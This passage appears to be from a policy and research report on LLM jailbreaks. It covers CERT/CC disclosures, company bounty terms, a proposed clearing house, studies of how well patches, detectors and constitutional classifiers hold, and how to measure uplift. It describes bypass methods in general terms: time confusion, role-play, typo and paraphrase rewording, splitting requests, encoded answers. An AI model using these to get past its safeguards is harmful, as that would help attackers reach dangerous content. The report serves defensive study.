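CERT/CC had already begun to treat jailbreaks as it treats software flaws. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that confused ChatGPT about which period of history it was discussing. After Dave Kuszmar reported it, CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

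CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed their prompt with a message that it violated the usage policies, but answered it anyway. This detail would have been useful to OpenAI because it showed that one safeguard had detected the violation without stopping the answer. The notice explains the idea behind the jailbreak but does not print a working prompt. It says OpenAI had mitigated the problem and quotes a spokesperson thanking the people who disclosed it, but does not describe the fix or any later test of it.

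A second notice, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), followed in April. It covers "Inception", another of Kuszmar's discoveries, and a jailbreak reported by Jacob Liddle. Inception worked on the chatbots of eight companies and Liddle's jailbreak on seven of them, with almost identical wording each time. Without a coordinator, Kuszmar would have had to find a way to report Inception to each of the eight companies.

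CERT/CC gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek 50 days' warning before publishing its notice, Meta 38 days and X only 17. The notice also makes it hard to tell which company fixed what. Its summary says that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the individual entries contain only one statement, from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called Inception a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the model's architecture and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice lists DeepSeek's chatbot among the affected services, yet gives the company's status as "Not Affected". It also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft.

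CERT/CC judged both jailbreaks in the second notice low severity on their own. The two notices show that an outside body can tell several AI companies about a jailbreak and publish on a schedule. They are much weaker evidence of how such a body would handle a jailbreak that gave expert help with a biological weapon, because even a general description of it might be dangerous.

### Reporting routes in 2026

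AI companies started paying for jailbreaks, but mainly through private programmes on a few subjects. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 and limited the programme to CBRN weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). A continuing version later offered up to $35,000.

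From May 2025, Anthropic also let people report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats that they had found on social media or forums, even if they had not written the exploit themselves.

OpenAI's first biology bounty was similar. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five questions, but only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool, and took applications for just two months. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was making the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubling the reward to $50,000.

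OpenAI also has two public programmes. One, the Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026 and covers problems such as prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition is similar to the reason the company gave in 2023 for excluding jailbreaks altogether.

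In November 2026 OpenAI sharply increased the rewards in its other public programme, the Security Bug Bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. The increase applies to software vulnerabilities and, as Pogorelec describes it, does not extend the programme to jailbreaks. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI regards jailbreaks as less important, because the $50,000 jailbreak reward is more than the base reward for most critical software flaws. However, only people OpenAI selects may compete for the $50,000, whereas anyone can look for software flaws.

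Anthropic has the most open reporting channel, which it created after the Fable 5 suspension. Anyone can report a hacking-related jailbreak of that model through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Anthropic said in June that it was also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

The table compares the main reporting routes. Its terms for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic's hacking programme are as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026.

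| Route | Scope | Pay | Secrecy terms | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology; accepted applicants only | $50,000, or less for partial success | NDA | None under the 2025 terms, which covered all prompts, answers and findings |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | AI misuse and agent flaws; jailbreaks excluded, with rare exceptions | Varies | Not given in the launch announcement | Not given in the launch announcement |
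| Anthropic, CBRN bounty | Universal jailbreaks on CBRN weapons; accepted applicants only | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5; open to anyone | None | No NDA | Yes, once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, email | Any jailbreak | None promised | No NDA to sign | Unclear for jailbreaks |
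| Google | Bounty excludes jailbreaks; feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | None | None agreed | No agreed terms |
| Meta | Bounty excludes jailbreaks | None | None agreed | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI | Bounty excludes jailbreaks; separate safety email address | None | None agreed | No agreed terms |

None of the routes in the table offers both a set reward for jailbreaks and the right to publish them, so a finder has to choose between getting paid and publishing.

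Even Anthropic's more generous terms let the company decide when researchers can publish. Its software bounty supports researchers' "right to publicly disclose" what they find, but asks them to say nothing until Anthropic gives written confirmation that they can. Under CERT/CC's policy, by contrast, a company cannot delay publication by not replying.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticism

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's three main complaints are that many companies have no official way to report a jailbreak, that existing programmes usually impose broad NDAs, and that companies grade reports against criteria outsiders can't see. Companies like to say that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. The same finding can also get a top rating from one company and little interest from another.

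They tried Google's alternatives themselves. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. The other option is a form for reporting illegal content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Both are for reporting a particular answer and leave no room to explain the method that produced it. An engineer would most need to know the method, since a reusable exploit can produce thousands of harmful answers.

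The criticism is slightly overstated in Anthropic's case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers, but Anthropic invites anyone to report one by email. An email address is a limited channel, as Barton-Cooper found with SpaceXAI. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but jailbreaks are outside that programme, so it isn't clear that the promise covers them.

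NDAs cause a further problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounty agreements don't clearly allow a finder to tell the other companies. In its public policies, by contrast, Anthropic encourages researchers to report shared flaws to every affected company and says it will never try to restrict them. But a researcher who has signed an NDA would have to follow it, so the permission is clearest for those with the least formal relationship with Anthropic.

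Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that written records of a model's risks could help somebody prove negligence. As evidence that AI companies take liability seriously, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would limit it. OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but it does not easily explain why OpenAI is one of only two companies they credit with a concrete route for jailbreak reports. Understaffing could explain SpaceXAI's automated reply just as well.

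The grades they cite from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, are also a poor measure of reporting channels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment in the summer of 2026, although Google had no programme for jailbreaks and the other two did. The grade covers so many other things that a missing channel seems to have little effect on it.

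### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A report of a successful jailbreak about a biological weapon may contain a working prompt and the dangerous answers it produced, and posting either could help an attacker before the company had a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Some programmes also give participants access to unreleased safeguards, as Anthropic's did in 2024 and 2025, and most companies would ask for an NDA in that situation whatever the subject.

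Limiting the number of participants has practical advantages too. Anthropic said it kept its 2025 bounty invitation-only to give people timely feedback. A public programme attracts more poor reports, and the problem has probably become worse now that people can generate them with AI. Anthropic warns that it may close AI-written reports to its software bounty if they are false or purely theoretical. CBRN jailbreaks are also hard to check, because few people have the expertise to tell whether an answer would work.

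These arguments justify vetting people and protecting prompts and answers, but they are a much weaker reason to forbid researchers from saying, after a fix, that a jailbreak existed and roughly how it worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would still protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms and inform governments and other affected companies.

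Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty: fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI had said much the same in 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's description is fairly accurate for patches that involve retraining a large model, but updating a classifier is much quicker.

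A slow fix is a better argument against paying for every variation than against accepting reports. Bug bounty programmes for software already deal with this problem. According to its policy, Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding tool. In the meantime it accepts reports of individual bypasses, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates. It also pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. Google could treat a jailbreak family the same way, and would at least learn which families were spreading.

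Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic has an open programme for hacking but a closed one for CBRN weapons. The timing supports them, since the hacking programme followed the government's order within weeks. But the subjects also differ, because security researchers have for decades expected to be able to publish their work, and a company can fix a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while no one can patch a nerve agent recipe. Those differences could justify stricter control over the model's answers on CBRN weapons but don't explain why people without an invitation should have no formal programme at all.

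### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Companies could adopt some of the proposals immediately. Besides narrower NDAs, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published grading criteria with a right of appeal, year-round programmes that cover many kinds of harm, and regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies. OpenAI had made its biology bounty permanent a month earlier, which partly met the demand for year-round programmes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the arrangement.

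In the longer term they want an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC. It would handle a report in four steps:

1. It accepts the report at any time of year, after checking the finder's identity and agreeing limited secrecy terms.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists checking whether the answers would really be useful.
3. It tells all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, sets an embargo, and helps the companies share fixes.
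4. After the embargo, it helps the finder publish, pays a bounty from a fund supplied by the companies, and adds the case to public statistics on how many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

This would have partly solved Barton-Cooper's problem with SpaceXAI, because somebody would have given him a proper answer, but it could not have forced SpaceXAI to fix anything. The public statistics are meant to create that pressure, and they would also provide evidence that most arguments about jailbreaking now lack.

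The plan has weaknesses. A collection of working jailbreaks for several leading models, some with verified answers about weapons, would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. Companies would pay for the bounties, which could make the clearing house reluctant to embarrass them. The duty to tell governments has also looked riskier since June 2026, when one report was followed within days by the loss of a model. Companies might cooperate less if they thought any report could have the same result. A common severity scale would help only if governments agreed to use it as a guide.

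Researchers have built part of the infrastructure for reporting AI flaws. On 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets anyone describe a flaw once and send the report to everyone who needs it. The team first audited 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity groups and collectors of AI flaws, and also drew on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains that people who found flaws often did not know what to report or where, and that the organisations that received reports rarely passed them on.

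FLARE-AI feeds reports into VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, team member McIlvenny says CERT/CC can then issue vulnerability notes and CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known security flaws. These would help companies that build products on an affected model learn of a problem. However, a CVE number normally refers to particular versions of a product, and a company can change a hosted chatbot without announcing a new version, so it may be hard to record when a jailbreak began or stopped working.

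At its launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. It saves finders from filling in a dozen forms, but it can't make recipients read the reports. A US government clearing house for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has promised to join, may provide another route. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration restricted Fable 5.

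### Whether jailbreakers would report

The third view assumes that many people would report jailbreaks if they had a decent way to do so. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. Commenters complained that the NDA would silence participants, who would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One said the subject interested them but signing an NDA "in this area is a lot to ask". These comments show that the terms put some people off, but not how many capable jailbreakers would otherwise have taken part.

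A better channel would also appeal to some jailbreakers more than others. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed in the hobby's first months were jailbreaking for fun, and filing a report offers little of that. Those who wanted recognition might accept a short embargo if they could publish afterwards under their own names. Jailbreakers who think companies shouldn't restrict their models at all have no reason to help with fixes. Criminals won't report either, though Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some people who find jailbreaks may sell them on the black market.

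It is hard to predict what one person will do. Pliny the Liberator is known for publishing jailbreaks quickly, but in July 2026, weeks after the Fable 5 suspension, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and declined to publish it, citing fear that publication would lead to bans on models.

Critics of public jailbreaking could welcome that decision, since nobody could copy the prompt. But Pliny's stated fear was losing access to models, not helping an attacker. Government action had given someone committed to publishing jailbreaks a reason to stay quiet, but the company still had no report it could use. If the jailbreak worked, it may have kept working for anyone else who discovered it.

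No public record shows whether Pliny told the company privately, whether anyone fixed the weakness, or whether an outsider confirmed that the jailbreak was universal. A clearing house could have tested the claim and recorded the result without releasing the prompt, but Pliny might have been very reluctant to take the jailbreak to one that automatically notified the government.

### Embargoes without a complete fix

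An embargo makes the most sense when a fix will end the danger. For ordinary software, the company issues an update, users install it, and the finder can then explain the flaw without exposing most of them. AI companies can change a hosted chatbot for every user at once, so the embargo for a simple classifier update could be quite short.

But such a patch usually blocks a technique and its close relatives, leaving some of the underlying weakness in place. If finders had to wait for a complete fix before publishing, they might never publish. For open-weight models, an embargo can give the developer time to improve the next version and warn companies that host the current one, but it cannot protect copies that people have already downloaded.

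Publishing a jailbreak also does less for the public than publishing a software flaw. Someone who learns that their router has a flaw can update or unplug it, but a person whom an attacker might harm with a chatbot's help can't do anything comparable. Businesses that build products on the model can add filters, and governments can question the developer. For everyone else, the main benefit of publication is the pressure it puts on the developer.

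Secrecy helps only until somebody else finds the same jailbreak, which weakens the case for permanent secrecy. If independent discoveries occur at random at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that nobody else finds the jailbreak within *T* days is e^(−λ*T*). At an average of one discovery every 100 days, that chance is 64% for a 45-day embargo but less than 3% for a year.

Nobody has measured this rate, and it must vary widely between models. Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 were so common in FAR.AI's tests that keeping another one secret would hardly hinder an attacker. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. A working one could be worth keeping confidential for much longer, because an attacker would have more trouble finding a substitute.

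Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and Anthropic may raise the grade if no fix is likely soon. Both rules describe risk sensibly, but together they give the company the most incentive to keep secret the weaknesses it cannot fix, which governments and business customers have most reason to know about.

A fixed deadline would suit jailbreaks better than an embargo that lasts until a complete fix. CERT/CC already sets such deadlines for software. A finder could still withhold some details when the deadline passes. CERT/CC's notices on jailbreaks, for example, named the affected products and explained the general idea but left out the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed NDAs would allow about the same amount of detail.

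Even a general description may reveal too much in some cases. The descriptions of Time Bandit and Inception probably taught experienced jailbreakers very little, because the ideas were close to the role-play that hobbyists had shared since 2022. But with a new way past strong classifiers, the general idea might be most of what an attacker needs. The first notice could then give only the affected model, the severity of the jailbreak, the date of the report and whether the company has a fix. Outsiders could still track how many serious jailbreaks each company had left unfixed, and for how long, without learning how to use them.

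## Do patches outlast the next round of jailbreaks?

Supporters of public jailbreaking expect each published exploit to leave models a little harder to break, while critics expect attackers to get around patches by changing a few words. Several research teams have tested whether a defence built against one set of jailbreaks also stops the next set.

### OpenAI's update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues tested the same 55 shared prompts, five from each of the 11 largest clusters in their collection, on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asked every question five times. The average attack success rate hardly changed between the March and June versions, then dropped from 0.671 to 0.103 in the 6 November version. In that version, 39 of the 55 prompts had success rates below 0.1, and the best prompt fell from 0.998 to 0.477.

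OpenAI did not say what it had changed, but the results suggest that the patched model was reacting to the jailbreak prompts and not to the questions inside them. Without a jailbreak, each of the three versions answered about 41% of the same questions, so the model had not become stricter about the questions themselves. When the researchers put a harmless sum such as 1 + 1 inside one of the blocked prompts, the model still refused.

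As one would expect, a patch of that kind was easy to get round by altering the exploit. Introducing random typos into 1%, 5% and 10% of the words raised the highest success rate from 0.477 to 0.517, 0.778 and 0.857 respectively. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 0.600, and having ChatGPT paraphrase them raised it to as much as 0.714. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a prompt's previous score.

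The patch held up better on average. Typos in 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 0.103 to 0.388, reversing about half of the drop caused by the update. At 10% the rate reached only 0.279, probably because so many errors spoiled some of the prompts. Someone who picked a prompt at random and reworded it would still have noticed the patch. But forum users recommend the prompts that work, and for the best of those, the patch made little difference after a few typos.

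The exact rates depend on an automated grader. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same style of grading on 330 newer jailbreak answers, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, missed every genuine success. But Shen and colleagues used the same method for all three versions, so the drop in November is much too large to be a grading error.

### How quickly shared jailbreaks change

A company that patches one prompt at a time will always be behind. A detector that learns what jailbreaks have in common could do better, if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues measured how long such a detector stays accurate.

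They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless chatbot requests from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from simulating which ones visitors to Jailbreak Chat would have picked, at ten a day. The other 900 came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after thorough relabelling. Almost every jailbreak in the combined set got its own harmful question so that the detector could not succeed by memorising questions.

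The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data and did not update it afterward. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

This result supports both sides. A detector trained only on data from the first month still caught about 94% of jailbreaks at the end of the year, so most people must have been reusing old exploits or revising them lightly. But once somebody finds an exploit that the detector misses, everyone who copies it gets through.

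Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, adding that week's prompts to the training data with the detector's own labels. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with accurate human labels did no better.

Self-labelling works only because shared jailbreaks change slowly. In any week, most new prompts are similar enough to familiar ones for the detector to label them correctly, so it learns each small change before the changes add up. Self-labelling also needs enough data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of data and retrained the detector monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% without retraining.

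The weekly detector missed most attacks of an entirely new kind. When the team tested it on two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. The team's other check, which swaps new questions into a suspicious prompt, caught 51% and 79%. That check starts from a harmful answer the model has already given, so a company can use it to find a new exploit but not to stop the exploit's first use.

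Jailbreaks may also change faster than this study suggests. Its 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from 76 exploits, so the same text recurs for months. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The users who wrote these prompts were trying to get past ChatGPT's own refusals, and would have had more reason to try something different if a detector had been blocking them every day.

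### Old prompts on newer models

Companies also weaken jailbreaks by replacing the model. Huang and colleagues ran 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, counting an attempt as successful only if the model completely answered the original question. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Some small models also resisted the jailbreaks, but only because they could not follow the more complicated ones and gave muddled answers.

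Prompts from online communities show a less regular pattern. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 of them between January and May 2025, mostly from Discord and Reddit. They altered each prompt in 71 ways, such as translating it or adding an emotional appeal, and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Overall, 2.0% of attempts succeeded. The success rate fell from 1.9% on the oldest OpenAI model tested to 0.6% on GPT-4.5, but rose from 0.9% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

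Claude 4 came out in May 2025, at the end of the collection period, so people had written most of these prompts for earlier models. A newer model can evidently be easier to break with older prompts. The size of the effect is uncertain because the graders classed 44.9% of all answers, and 59% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, as neutral, meaning neither a clear refusal nor full compliance. A slightly different line between neutral answers and the rest could change the ranking.

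The 2.0% figure also understates what a good prompt can do, because the average includes weak prompts and prompts that may have been ruined by alterations. Gasmi and colleagues also did not test any prompt before and after a patch, so their results compare models but cannot show how long a fix lasts.

Luck explains part of this unevenness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test of 3,212 prompts on 12 models. Only 4.7% of the prompts worked at least 90% of the time on every model, and 6.7% worked at most 10% of the time on every model. The rest had intermediate success rates or rates that varied between models. Reliable jailbreaks also carried over less often to models built on a different base model. An old prompt can therefore stop working on a new model without anyone patching it, and a prompt that used to fail may start to work. Forum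 users may have mistaken some of these chance differences for patches.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates almost never worked on either model, while a program that kept revising its attack succeeded in between 5% and 9% of its attempts. The study also tested the newer Fable 5.1. On the two kinds of attack used on all three models, the success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1.

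This suggests that, at least on Anthropic's models, patches and new releases have weakened "hard" jailbreaks, which anyone can paste, more than "soft" ones, which a user who knows how can adapt during a conversation.

### Blocking a class from one example

Companies can generate variations of a known jailbreak themselves instead of waiting for users to invent them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested training on these machine-written variations, as Anthropic does in its classifier updates. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they assumed that the company had seen one successful example, then generated 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful requests.

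The classifier cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants, such as the same attack with an extra layer of disguise, by a factor of more than 15. With reductions of that size, a jailbreak that had worked half the time would work about once in 500 attempts in its familiar form and once in 30 as a new variant. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

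Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a filter to search for. The patterns worked well against attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effect on the variants. OpenAI's November 2023 update had a similar weakness, which is consistent with a patch that depended heavily on wording.

Producing more imitations greatly improved the trained classifier, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. That makes the method cheap and strengthens the argument that jailbreakers are useful testers, because a company can get a broad patch from a single public post. The company still has to see that post or find the exploit in its own records. The experiment also used only variants that the researchers had thought of, and a determined attacker might stray further from the original.

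### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic builds its classifiers around forbidden subjects rather than known exploits. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers for every item. Anthropic translates and rewords them, wraps some in known jailbreaks, and uses the results to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. To cover a new subject, it changes the constitution and generates new data.

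After each token, the classifier for answers estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the model partway through. This makes attacks harder because an attacker who fools the main model must also get the dangerous answer past a classifier that was not part of the role-play.

To see how much each layer contributed, Anthropic reran a sample of prompts from its first bounty programme:

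- A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them.
- Normal safety training reduced this to 14%.
- Adding the classifier for requests brought it down to 2%.
- Using both classifiers brought it down to 0.5%.

The starting figure is low, probably because many contestants had disguised their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model gave no useful answer. The classifiers still accounted for nearly all of the protection. By comparison, the best of three general-purpose filters that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by only 0.091.

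The version that contestants attacked was far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then greatly expanded the list of harmless topics and readjusted the thresholds, which cut extra refusals to 0.38%. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, the new version reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. Human attackers were more successful than the automated tests, and one team found a universal jailbreak during the public challenge of February 2025.

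Later testers found two general weaknesses. They could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless without the request. Both methods worked because one classifier read only requests and the other read only answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's fix, an "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the request that produced it. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it needed 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers.

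Anthropic recovered the cost by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. At each token *t* the probe estimates the probability of harm as

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

where *ψ*ₜ stands for the activations, *w* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. During training Anthropic averages the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word does not set it off. If the score passes a threshold, a full classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two verdicts, giving the probe slightly more weight. In a month of live traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges went to the second stage.

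| System | Computing needed, relative to the older pair | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and convincing. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses, only 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older pair and one in 198,000 on the final system. Assuming independent attempts, testers would find at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time if the final system were only as strong as the two-stage version without a probe, and about 12% of the time if it were only as strong as the older pair.

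Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares the final system with the 0.38% rate measured in 2025. The drop is about a third when the baseline is the older pair as retuned for this comparison. The two-stage version without a probe refused fewer queries than the final system.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours. None had found one for the two-stage version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. When a bounty turns up no universal jailbreak, it therefore shows that finding one takes a lot of effort, but one may still exist.

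Jailbreaks that survive patches can also be less useful. Two that relied on splitting up requests and disguising answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. That protection may be temporary, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) indicates that stronger models lose less ability when jailbroken.

### What a low false positive rate means at scale

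Jailbreaks are rare among ordinary requests, so most of the requests that even an accurate detector blocks can be harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are jailbreaks. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000 harmless requests. If it also caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues' weekly detector did, it would block nearly all 100, and only about one blocked request in 11 would be a jailbreak.

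In general, if a fraction *π* of requests are jailbreaks, and the detector catches a share *c* of them and wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless requests, the share of blocked requests that are jailbreaks is

*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is 0.0001, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.01% for half of the blocked requests to be jailbreaks. Catching more jailbreaks barely raises that share. In the same illustration, retraining the detector weekly would stop about four more jailbreaks a day than leaving it unchanged, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would avoid blocking 500 harmless requests.

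The main advantage of checking in two stages is that far fewer requests are refused. At the rate Anthropic measured, the probe would flag about 55,000 of the million requests. Refusing them all would be intolerable, but the second check reduces the refusals to about 500. These figures are also a reason against automatic bans. If each request came from a different person, a company that closed an account after every block in this example would lose about ten innocent customers for each jailbreaker it banned.

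### Which patches last, and what they cost

A patch that matches an exploit's wording is quick to make and works until somebody rewords the exploit, which in 2023 could take only a few tries. It still blocks people who paste an old copy unchanged, and they are probably the largest group of the exploit's users. It can also block harmless role-play that looks similar.

A classifier trained on many variations of an attack lasts longer, usually until someone finds a new kind. It needs frequent retraining on fresh examples. Public jailbreakers provide some of these, so their posts help defenders as well as attackers. The protection can still be narrow, as with Anthropic's July 2026 classifier for Fable 5, which targeted one reported technique.

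The most durable patches check the request and the answer together. An attacker who invents a new character or story still has to disguise the model's answer, which takes work and can make the answer worse. These checks now add almost no computation, but they still refuse some requests from people who work near the forbidden subjects, and they protect only the subjects a company chooses to guard.

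Attackers still find workarounds after a patch, but these are not always as easy to use. On closely guarded subjects, jailbreaking has shifted from people who paste prompts towards experts with time and automated tools. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among its fixed attacks, which is consistent with that shift. Attackers can also switch to a less protected product, where another company's patch makes very little difference.

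Hobbyists deserve part of the credit for the stronger defences. Anthropic used known jailbreak techniques to generate training data for its first classifiers, and some of those techniques began on public forums. But most of the training data was synthetic, and paid testers found many of the weaknesses that led to the 2026 design. A company that only blocked each public jailbreak as it appeared would have gained little lasting protection.

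## How much does a public jailbreak add to what an attacker can already do?

A jailbreak that survives every patch still does little harm if its answers are wrong, or if the person using it could have got the same help elsewhere. Somebody who finds a jailbreak on a forum could otherwise have used a search engine, downloaded an open-weight model or tried to write a jailbreak of their own. The uplift from publication is therefore roughly

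*U* = *J* − max(*S*, *O*, *W*)

where *J* is what the person can achieve with the published jailbreak, and *S*, *O* and *W* are what they could achieve with a search engine, an open-weight model and a jailbreak they wrote themselves. If any one of the three alternatives is nearly as good, publication adds little. Researchers have mostly measured these quantities separately, on different tasks and models, so the formula is a way to organise the evidence and not something anyone can calculate.

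### Broken refusals and useful answers

Attack success rates often overestimate *J*, because many tests count any answer that is not a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The full answers they got were generally empty or incoherent.

They built StrongREJECT, the test OpenAI later used on GPT-5, to measure usefulness as well as willingness. It has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, and a language model grades each answer with the formula

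score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 0 to 1 how specific and how convincing the answer is. To check the grader, five people rated 1,361 answers on the same scale. Counting every non-refusal as a success overstated their ratings by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader overstated them by only 0.01.

Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on the full set of requests. On GPT-4o, the best one scored 0.74 and only six scored above 0.3. But an attacker who used the most effective jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95. A large public collection may therefore be much more useful than any single prompt in it, at least to an attacker who tries them all.

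Two further experiments separated a model's ability from its willingness. In one, the researchers gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model trained to answer anything, so any change in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In the other, they put 171 harmless exam questions inside the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse.

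StrongREJECT cannot measure uplift by itself. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer competently within an hour, to make grading easier and avoid publishing anything dangerous. Even a perfect score may therefore mean only that the jailbreak saved an attacker an hour of searching.

### The jailbreak tax

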